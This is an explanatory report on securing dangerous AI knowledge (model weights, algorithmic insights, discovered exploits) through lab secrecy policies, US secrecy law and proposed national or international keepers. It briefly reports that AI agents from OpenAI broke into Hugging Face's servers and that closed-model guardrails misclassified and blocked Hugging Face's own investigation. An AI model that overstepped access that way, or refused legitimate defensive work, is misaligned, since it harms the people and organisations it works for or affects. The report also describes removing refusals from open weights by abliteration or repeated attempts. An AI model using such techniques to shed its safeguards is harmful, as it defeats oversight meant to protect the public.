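# Keeping dangerous AI knowledge secure: who would hold it and how it would be protected

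## What the secrets are and what a keeper would do

Some knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm if it spread. One example is the files that hold the most capable AI models, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Others are the research ideas that make such models cheap to build, and the dangerous things that models discover, such as a flaw in software that much of the world relies on. Several proposals would entrust this knowledge to a keeper, a person or body that holds it and decides who may see or use it. Proposed keepers include a single research group, a company, a government and an international organisation. The keeper's work differs greatly depending on the kind of secret.

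### Weights and safeguards

The model behind a chatbot such as Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. Before training, the weights are random and the program produces gibberish. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the program, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. For the largest models, this takes months and many thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights hold the information and abilities the model has gained.

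All this expense produces a file that can be copied like any other. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic kept the weights of its model Claude in a terabyte-sized file when the company had roughly 300 employees. A terabyte fits on an ordinary portable drive. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft.

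Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed, which means they keep the weights to themselves and let customers send in questions over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The difference matters a great deal for safeguards. Developers train some safeguards into the weights by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. The rest are outside the model and include software that screens questions and answers, staff who watch for misuse, and the power to close an account. These outside safeguards work only while the developer controls the computer on which the model runs, so they no longer apply if a thief copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

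A copy of the weights keeps the model's trained-in refusals, but they are weak protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that someone who holds the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI's testers did not need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because it declined hacking tasks only occasionally and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A common way of removing refusals altogether is called abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 search results for "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of these listings may be variants of one another, but the count suggests that the technique needs no rare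 skill.

Most of this evidence comes from models whose developers chose to publish them. It also applies to stolen models, because a thief, like a lawful downloader, has the file and no supervision. No one can recall the file afterwards. Copies can be shared and run on private machines that developers can't monitor.

### Three kinds of secret

Besides weights, the secrets include algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Some apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve it. Others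 make a finished model run faster or answer better.

Such insights are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Developers were also increasing the computation they used for training about fivefold a year, so effective training computation grew roughly fifteenfold a year. A group short of chips could therefore make up part of the shortfall with stolen ideas.

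DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 and R1 models nearly matched leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with a tenth of the computation or less, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this at least partly to algorithmic innovation. But DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million can mislead, because it covers only the final training run. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

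Stolen weights and stolen insights give a thief different things. A thief with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen insight has no effect until someone with chips, data and skilled engineers applies it, but then it improves every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who obtained RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained a lasting advantage in making any model usable. The two secrets also overlap, because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

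The third kind of secret is a dangerous discovery or capability, such as a working method of attack, the design of a pathogen, or the knowledge that a certain model can supply such things. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Protecting a model's weights protects the capability while it stays inside the model. But once the model has written the answer down, as a page of text or a short piece of code, the answer is a separate secret that securing the weights does not protect. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 are secrets of this third kind.

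The three differ most in size. A terabyte file takes time to move and leaves traces on a network. An insight may take tens of thousands of lines of code or only a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop believed that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Many discoveries are also small; the genetic sequence of a virus, for example, is a short text file.

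Another difficulty is the number of people who must know each secret. Most users of a model, inside the company or out, only need to send it questions, so in principle very few people need to be able to copy the weights. In practice, more people have had that ability. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, observed that the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 31 authors, and that each developer on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the models. Insights are harder than weights to restrict to a few people, because engineers cannot apply a technique without learning it. Only two or three people may know about a newly discovered weakness at first, but more people have to learn of it if anyone is to repair it.

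Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years. It loses its value when a better technique comes along or somebody else has the same idea. A discovered weakness is dangerous until those at risk have fixed it, but it stays secret only until someone else finds it. Model weights are worth keeping secret until others can get an equally capable model without stealing one.

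### Information that does harm by being known

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general problem an "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom separates hazards by the form that the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when pointing to material that is already public causes harm. Someone who wants to do damage has many possible methods to consider, and a public debate about the most worrying one shortens the search. Model weights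 are close to a pure data hazard, but algorithmic insights are mostly idea hazards, so guarding files is only part of keeping AI knowledge secure.

Bostrom's most awkward point for a keeper is that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. Before the first nuclear explosion, a government had to weigh the cost of a bomb programme against the chance that no bomb would work. The explosion removed that doubt, even for governments that had learned nothing about the design. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be a parallel in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept as an example of an insight that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI showed its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong,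 dates the first really capable open counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, to four months later, whereas an open model had taken more than a year to replicate GPT-4. The timing fits Bostrom's argument but cannot establish it, because DeepSeek may already have been working along the same lines.

Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. A keeper therefore has to consider what its refusals reveal. How much weight these risks deserve remains open, since Bostrom classifies the ways knowledge can cause harm but deliberately doesn't assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

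### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight releases give a rough measure of how long secret weights can keep a given level of ability from becoming public, because anyone can use a model once its weights are published. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because 8 points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

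In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, for hacking skills only. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks unaided. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks lack the active defenders of a real company. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

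The gap may no longer be closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the successor model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of cyber skills. AISI had cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which found that the newest open model had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

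The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that held for Epoch's index, the gap would be closer to eight months than four. However, the analysis also notes that some private testers may have run the open models on outside services that degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap.

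On any of these figures, keeping weights secret delays wider access by months, and that delay has some value. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same tools without the safeguards. Half a year is plenty of time to fix a browser but very little to replace the encryption in banks and power grids. For anyone who steals the weights, there is no lag. If a developer holds a model back, the lag may be longer than the published figure, since Epoch and AISI both count from release dates and a company has its model for some time before release.

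### Five tasks

A keeper that wanted to use those months well would have to decide what to withhold, store it, give some users access, warn defenders, and answer to someone for how it handled the other four tasks.

A keeper has to decide what to keep secret before deciding how to protect it, and the security literature mostly leaves that first decision open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list considerations, including the harm an insight could enable and the likelihood that others will find it independently, but leave the judgement to the organisation concerned. Storage has had far more attention. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the strongest states.

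A keeper has to admit some users, because a secret can't protect anyone if nobody can use it. A keeper can therefore err by being too strict. CBS News reports that when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's own investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Warning defenders carries the opposite danger, because attackers can learn from the warning too. Even a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

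Holding a keeper accountable is difficult for a related reason. A keeper that withholds information asks outsiders to believe that the information is dangerous and that the keeper isn't just protecting a commercial lead. It can't prove this by showing them the secret, so someone independent has to be able to examine it.

"Keeper" here covers several proposals that differ over who should hold what. Some concern researchers who withhold their own results, some concern companies that restrict their models, and others concern governments or an international body. No single body does all five tasks. AI companies currently do the most, since they store the weights, choose their users and decide what to release, while a public institute such as AISI tests models and alerts defenders.

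## Researchers who keep their own secrets

A researcher who makes a dangerous discovery is the first to know about it, and has to decide whom to tell before anyone else can help. This decision comes up often in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An idea that helps researchers understand or control a model may also help someone build a stronger one. Two small alignment organisations, MIRI and Conjecture, have publicly explained how they decide what to withhold.

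### Secrecy by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its work in 2018. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written by its executive director, Nate Soares, introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

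MIRI was trying to find clear concepts for problems that nobody could yet state precisely, and Soares could not tell whether success would also speed up AI. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic makes a computer track an upper and a lower bound for each result, which limits errors but makes nothing faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If its ideas turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might do harm. Since it could take years to see where an idea led, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

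Soares's other main argument was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that their ideas might help the wrong people, and many of them shied away from lines of thought whose consequences they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out, because they could have an idea first and worry about publication later. Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He likened MIRI's early work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the physics into a few equations.

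Even with a default, someone has to choose what to release. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) recommended that each large AI developer set up a review board with members from its safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about how a release might contribute to a catastrophe or intensify the race between developers, and the board would advise them to publish the work, withhold it or remove some details. The workload looked manageable, because OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022 and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to examine just three to ten decisions in full. They were less sure that the board would be independent, because a reviewer who knows that the executives want to publish may fear retaliation for objecting.

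### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, a start-up that works on alignment, wrote and published detailed secrecy rules for its staff. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This includes code, techniques and theories that make training faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture is using a published technique, or is merely interested in one, because its interest would draw others to the idea. The policy does not cover facts that would only embarrass the company, so managers cannot use it to hide them.

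The rules sort projects into three classes.

| Class | Who may know | How to admit someone | How to make it more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Any member may propose a person and any other may object; the coordinator settles disputes and holds a veto | All members and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as another alignment organisation | A member may tell someone in a named group, after discussing the risks, and must then inform colleagues | All members must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
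| Public | Anyone | No permission needed | Already open, and impossible to take back |

When a project starts at Conjecture, its leader meets the company's "infohazard coordinator", who in 2022 was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They go over what the project covers, what exists in writing, who knows about it and who needs to, and then they choose a secrecy class. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. Conjecture classifies whole projects instead of single ideas because people can keep track of a few boundaries more easily than a hundred. The drawback is that harmless material in a secret project is kept secret too.

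Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about the project and any details they may share more widely. The coordinator is on every list. Conjecture admits that the document is a small security risk, presumably because a thief who found it would know whom to approach. It advises staff to talk about secret work instead of writing about it where they can, and warns them that a shared Google document keeps deleted passages in its history.

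Fewer people have to agree to make a project more secret than to open it up. Whoever wants the change has to persuade the coordinator, and usually the project leader too. Everyone who already knows about the project then has to read the policy and go on the list. Conjecture advises doing this rarely and carefully, because trying to withdraw something can draw attention to it.

After a leak, Conjecture advises telling the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard the information, because the right way to deal with them depends heavily on the circumstances. The coordinator judges whether the leak was deliberate, and everyone who shares the secret can see how the coordinator reached that judgement. The company immediately fires anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior executives. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession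 takes over, perhaps with outside reviewers. The company treats honest mistakes leniently so that people will report them quickly.

These rules make it much easier to hide a project than to release one, which is sensible because a group can publish later what it withholds now but cannot take back what it has published. However, secrets accumulate under such rules, and Conjecture itself notes that a hundred secrets are harder to keep than one. Readers who commented on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on the forum LessWrong saw other problems. One noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because every member must agree to relax it. Another expected the outside reviewers to make decisions take months instead of days. The same reader worried that a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with, and suggested that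 two people should know everything.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture restricts access even among colleagues who trust one another, and it justifies this with a short calculation. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same probability *p* of keeping it, and that one person's lapse makes no difference to anyone else's. The probability that all *n* of them keep it is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

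P(no leak) = *p*ⁿ

A group of 30 people has a 74% chance of keeping a secret if each member is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. The chance falls as the group grows. For 100 people who are each 99% reliable, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each of them would need to be about 99.9% reliable for the group to have a 90% chance of keeping its secret.

Conjecture chose these reliabilities as illustrations and did not measure them. The formula also assumes that lapses are independent, but colleagues share habits and training. If lapses are concentrated in a few careless teams, the chance of no leak is higher than the formula gives. But the formula ignores time. If each person had a 99% chance of keeping quiet for one year, 30 people would have only a 22% chance of all keeping quiet for five years. The formula also leaves out theft. Conjecture designed the policy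 to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left defence against spies to later policies.

By the same arithmetic, compartmentalization limits how much a leak reveals but does not make a leak less likely. Suppose the 100 people are split into ten projects of ten, each with its own secret. Each secret now has about a 90% chance of being kept, because only ten people know it. The chance that all ten are kept is still 37%, but a leak from one project gives away only a tenth of what the company knows. Conjecture's coordinator is an exception, because one lapse by someone who knows every secret could expose them all. Adding a second such person, as the reader suggested, would ease the strategic problem but increase this risk.

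### Sharing secrets between groups

Rules like Conjecture's assume that a researcher has colleagues, but many alignment researchers work alone and publish on public forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some of them adopted the word "exfohazard" for information that should not leave the group that holds it. They wanted a new word because people used "infohazard" both for information that harms whoever hears it and for information that endangers everyone if it spreads.

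One forum contributor had begun writing posts that seemed too risky to publish and wanted to choose who could read each one. As a stopgap, the contributor sent unlisted links to a few trusted people, but this worked only with people it was socially acceptable to message. Others liked the idea of private research groups on the forum, though one feared the social effects of an official list of trusted people.

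The sharpest objection, made by several participants, was that a determined government could read anything on the forum. Someone apparently from LessWrong's own team conceded in reply that the site could not keep out even a determined individual. One participant advised anyone with a truly dangerous idea to write it on paper, or on a computer physically unable to go online, and to discuss it only where there were no microphones. Another pointed out that if only the most capable intelligence services could break in, researchers would be hiding their ideas from everyone except the most dangerous readers.

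In September 2022, a writer using the name porby published the most developed proposal for a shared store, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. It opens with an imaginary researcher who works alone and discovers a trick that makes models behave better but also learn extremely fast. The researcher ought to tell someone but has no trusted contacts, and telling the wrong person might do great harm.

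porby wanted a central repository in which submitting material would be easy and reading it would be hard. Researchers from any organisation, or none, could send in anything from a question to a complete paper with its data and code, and could set a minimum level of access for each item. Every reader would need explicit approval. The more sensitive the material, the harder approval would be to get, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive items. The levels could not form a simple ladder, because a company might want to keep its work from a rival's employees however trustworthy they were. Readers would also sign confidentiality contracts. porby did not name a body to vet them, but did give them a duty. Since contributors could not search the repository themselves, some readers would have to watch what came in, notice when two people were working on the same problem and offer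 advice.

The repository was to have the ordinary security a business customer would expect, with everything encrypted. porby argued that this was enough because the repository would hold alignment research that overlapped a little too much with capability research to publish. It would not be a "repository of doom" that gathered the most dangerous secrets in one place, so its designers could ignore threats such as someone kidnapping a reader. Anyone who wanted secrets of that kind could get them more easily by offering a senior researcher at an AI company a great deal of money.

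porby then asked about a dozen people in the field what they thought. They generally felt that the system might be useful if it caught on, but it did not solve a problem that any of them actually had. porby also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway. On the work of connecting researchers who could not see each other's material, there were "zero enthusiastic takers". The project would have had to pay some of the best-informed and most trusted people in a small field to coordinate research when they could have been doing it. porby concluded that the gap was real but that this design did not fill it well.

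Another forum writer thought porby had asked the wrong question, because a shared store would solve a problem for the field as a whole, not one that individuals would notice. The writer suggested a simpler arrangement in which one or more alignment organisations would run a single private workspace, and outsiders could join by signing a confidentiality agreement. This would remove most of the coordinating work, but every member could read everything, so the risk of a leak would rise with the number of members.

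### Could ordinary security protect the worst secrets?

porby's case for ordinary security depends on what the repository contains, and it fails if the contents are the most dangerous results in the field. Hiring a researcher gets an attacker what one person knows. Breaking into the repository would get everything that everyone had submitted, so a collection of such results would be worth far more effort than any single contributor. The comparison with hiring also works against porby, because if money can buy a senior researcher, it can buy a reader. A repository of that kind would have to resist bribery and coercion as well as hackers, which calls for the upper end of RAND's scale of security levels.

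The organisers also could not keep dangerous results out, because someone has to read a submission to judge how dangerous it is, and by then it is in the system. The discovery porby imagined would be among the most dangerous things in the repository. porby admitted that the example was exaggerated and that a researcher who made such a discovery should take extra care, but the repository was meant precisely for researchers with no trusted contacts.

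Wasil and colleagues were more optimistic about a similar store. In their scheme, researchers would write up a risky finding, time-stamp it and place it in an encrypted private repository. They would publish it once another team had published something similar, or after a set period if they wished. The time stamp would let them claim credit for a discovery they had kept secret, as Robert Hooke did in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram. Wasil and colleagues thought the repository would carry "only marginal risks of leaks or espionage", although they also stressed the need to protect it from adversaries. Their working example was a registry where social scientists file their trial plans before collecting data. Few people want to steal those plans, so they are much easier to keep private than risky AI findings.

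Researchers can claim credit for a discovery without putting it in a central store. A researcher can publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document, and keep the document on paper in a safe. The hash does not reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. The few results that would interest a government are probably safer with their discoverers and a very small number of advisers than collected in one place behind ordinary security.

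### What secrecy costs research

When Soares announced MIRI's policy, he said the institute would find it harder to recruit people, attract donors and get useful criticism from outside. Other researchers would lose the benefit of MIRI's ideas, and the longer it kept a result secret, the more likely someone else was to spend time finding the same thing. He expected these costs to be substantial but predicted that the policy would still speed up MIRI's research significantly.

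Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress in the research that its leaders had been most excited about. In a summary that MIRI (2020) posted on LessWrong, Soares said this research had "largely failed". In 2023, MIRI began to put policy work and public communication ahead of research.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure. MIRI had chosen an exceptionally hard problem, and its leaders thought that alignment researchers elsewhere, most of whom published freely, had also made little progress on it. But any speed that secrecy added was not enough for the work to succeed, and the evidence that it added any is MIRI's own account. Since most of the work stayed private, outsiders could not tell whether it contained anything dangerous, or whether it failed for reasons that a critic would have spotted. Even if a group uses a hash to prove later that it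 had a result on a certain date, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the result was worth hiding.

The best inside account of the drawbacks of secrecy is *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), a written conversation among members of a small team that Soares mentored. Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the team, but could share their own as they saw fit. They struggled to separate the two because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, they would have had to trace which of his ideas it came from, and Kwa said that this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed theories from the team because he thought them too close to ideas that could make AI more capable.

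Kwa came to think the team had been too cautious. When the team finally discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, an outside alignment researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, thought the rules were basically reasonable and learned a great deal, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa and Gillen also blamed poor communication with Soares and a lack of research experience, so secrecy was at most one of several causes of the failure.

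Secrecy can also hide work from colleagues in the same organisation. A former MIRI researcher recalled being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. An executive was supposed to put people with similar projects in touch. One forum commenter thought this secrecy made no sense among colleagues who presumably all understood the danger. Another defended the rules and pointed out that some intelligence agencies have stricter ones. But those agencies employ people to connect work that secrecy keeps separate, and porby found nobody in alignment research who was eager to do that.

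Groups can reduce some of these drawbacks by making exceptions. MIRI let one new researcher work in public, according to *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, and a commenter on that post argued that the policy should help researchers rather than burden them with procedure. A group can also show its work to a few outside critics in confidence, though this adds people who might leak it.

Kwa suggested a different compromise. He thought his team was unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once, so it could have worked in public until it began to get impressive results, then gone private. The team would have received criticism early on, when it most needed it and had the least to hide. The weakness of this plan is that rivals would notice when the team suddenly stopped publishing and might infer that it had found something. They would get no such signal from a team that had been secretive from the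 start.

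## Governments and international bodies as keepers

A research group can impose secrecy only on people who join it, while a state can also bar people from publishing even if they never agreed to secrecy, and imprison them if they publish anyway. Two United States laws from the early Cold War give the government this power over private citizens, one covering nuclear information and the other inventions. People who want governments to keep AI knowledge secret often use these laws as a starting point.

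### Information that is born secret

Most official secrets become secret only when an official classifies them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. Nuclear information, by contrast, is secret by default. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, Congress carried the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, over into peacetime law in 1946 and called the protected information Restricted Data. The US Department of Energy's published definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to generate energy. The only exception is data that the government has expressly removed from the category.

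Everything in these fields is therefore secret until someone declassifies it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that information becomes Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if its author has never seen a classified file. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The government can also ask a court to block such a disclosure before it happens.

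In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the US government sought to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the principle from public material and interviews with scientists and government employees. The government conceded that much of the science was public but objected that Morland had brought together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, Robert Warren, was uneasy about restraining the press but granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson note that once he was satisfied that the article could do harm, he assumed the magazine had reason to believe it could.

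In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that revealed much of what the government was trying to keep secret. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive* before a higher court could rule, and the magazine published its article that November. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* calls the case the only court test of the government's power to stop such a publication in advance, "with inconclusive results".

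The injunction stopped the magazine from publishing Morland's account for about six months, but it could not stop other people from working out the same answer. The lawsuit also created what Bostrom would call an attention hazard, because by suing, the government showed amateurs that the account was worth studying.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works through the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Applicants must describe their inventions well enough for a skilled person to make them, and the office normally publishes those descriptions. Before publication, staff screen applications for possible threats to national security and send the worrying ones to a defence agency. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a USPTO notice, explains that if the head of the agency concludes that publication would be detrimental to national security, the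 patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order. It describes three types of order: one mainly prevents unlawful exports, another makes the inventor treat the application like any other classified document, and a third covers the remaining cases.

An order lasts a year, but the defence agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor may ask the patent office to lift it, and the office forwards the request to the agency for a decision. The office expects about five such requests a year.

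Nestor (2026) reports in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The last version the public can read, from 1971, includes chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. An inventor who talks about the invention risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The law allows inventors to claim compensation, but a congressional committee reported in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

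The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, counted 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government had imposed 356 of them that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The latest count, 6,543 for fiscal 2025, comes from less formal sources but fits the official series. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page since updated, reports 102 new orders and 30 lifted, which gives that total. Few of the orders fall on private inventors with no government contract. *Your patent sucks*, an online talk about the system, reports none in fiscal 2024 and 18 in fiscal 2025.

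### Could these laws reach AI research?

Zhang and Henderson read the Atomic Energy Act as already applying to some AI models. A model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources, as Morland did. If users can extract such information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be born secret. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. No court has ruled on these questions.

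Even if the courts agreed, the Act would cover AI only where it carried nuclear information. A cheaper way to train models, the design of a virus and a method of breaking a common cipher are not Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct such secrets. They suggest that governments may do better to concentrate on later steps. In the nuclear case, the obvious one is obtaining plutonium or uranium.

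The Invention Secrecy Act has no such limit on its subject matter. As written, it could let a defence agency have a secrecy order placed on an AI technique as soon as someone applied to patent it. But an AI company can avoid the law by keeping a valuable technique as a trade secret, since it doesn't need a patent to run a set of weights. Nestor also points out that an order can arrive when the invention is already public, because inventors may disclose an invention up to a year before applying for a patent. A change that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance.

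The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, ranked ten tools the US government might use on AI for national security, from most to least likely. Secrecy orders came sixth and the born-secret doctrine last, behind more ordinary measures such as research funding and export controls.

Congress could pass a law to classify AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat that act as a precedent but think the authority would have to come from Congress. They also expect a constitutional challenge, because classifying research would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If they are right, the government would have the strongest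 legal authority over weights, which are already the easiest secret to define, and the weakest over ideas.

Scher works at MIRI, which restricted its own publications, and is now studying how a state could restrict everyone's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further than either American statute. It would prohibit some research outright, including work that makes AI more capable without using more computation, and it suggests that countries start with controls on publication and funding. It is unsettled how much of this existing law would support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the legal precedents for protecting algorithmic secrets among the questions that still need research.

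A government can avoid most of these difficulties by running or funding the research itself, because ordinary classification covers work done on its behalf. Some proposals for a public keeper would take this approach.

### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that none should have sole command of them. In a podcast interview that month, quoted in *Control Plane*, he expected a "joint venture between cloud providers, labs, and the government". At the very least, he said, intelligence agencies would have to run the labs' security.

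The companies would become something like defence contractors, and their leading researchers would move to a secure site. The president and the national security agencies would make the main decisions, and Congress and the courts would act as a check on them. Close allies might join, and civilian uses would follow once the urgent military work was done. Aschenbrenner presented this partly as advice and partly as a forecast.

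A project like this would make it easier to vet staff, isolate computers and prosecute leakers. But it would also give one government control of the technology and everything known about it, and give rival states a strong reason to steal or sabotage the work.

### One international laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory belonging to many countries. A treaty would make MAGIC the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI models above a certain size. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block anyone else's training runs above that size, and would control the supply of AI chips so that nobody could build a secret rival. Miotti worked at Conjecture, the company with the detailed secrecy rules.

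MAGIC would hold all the weights at one heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore, on computers with no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, and MAGIC would check their backgrounds and monitor their private lives. They could go to prison for disclosing classified work and could not take a similar job elsewhere after leaving. Member states would receive the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but reviewers would check every result before it left the building. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, promises "democratic oversight" by world leaders advised by experts.

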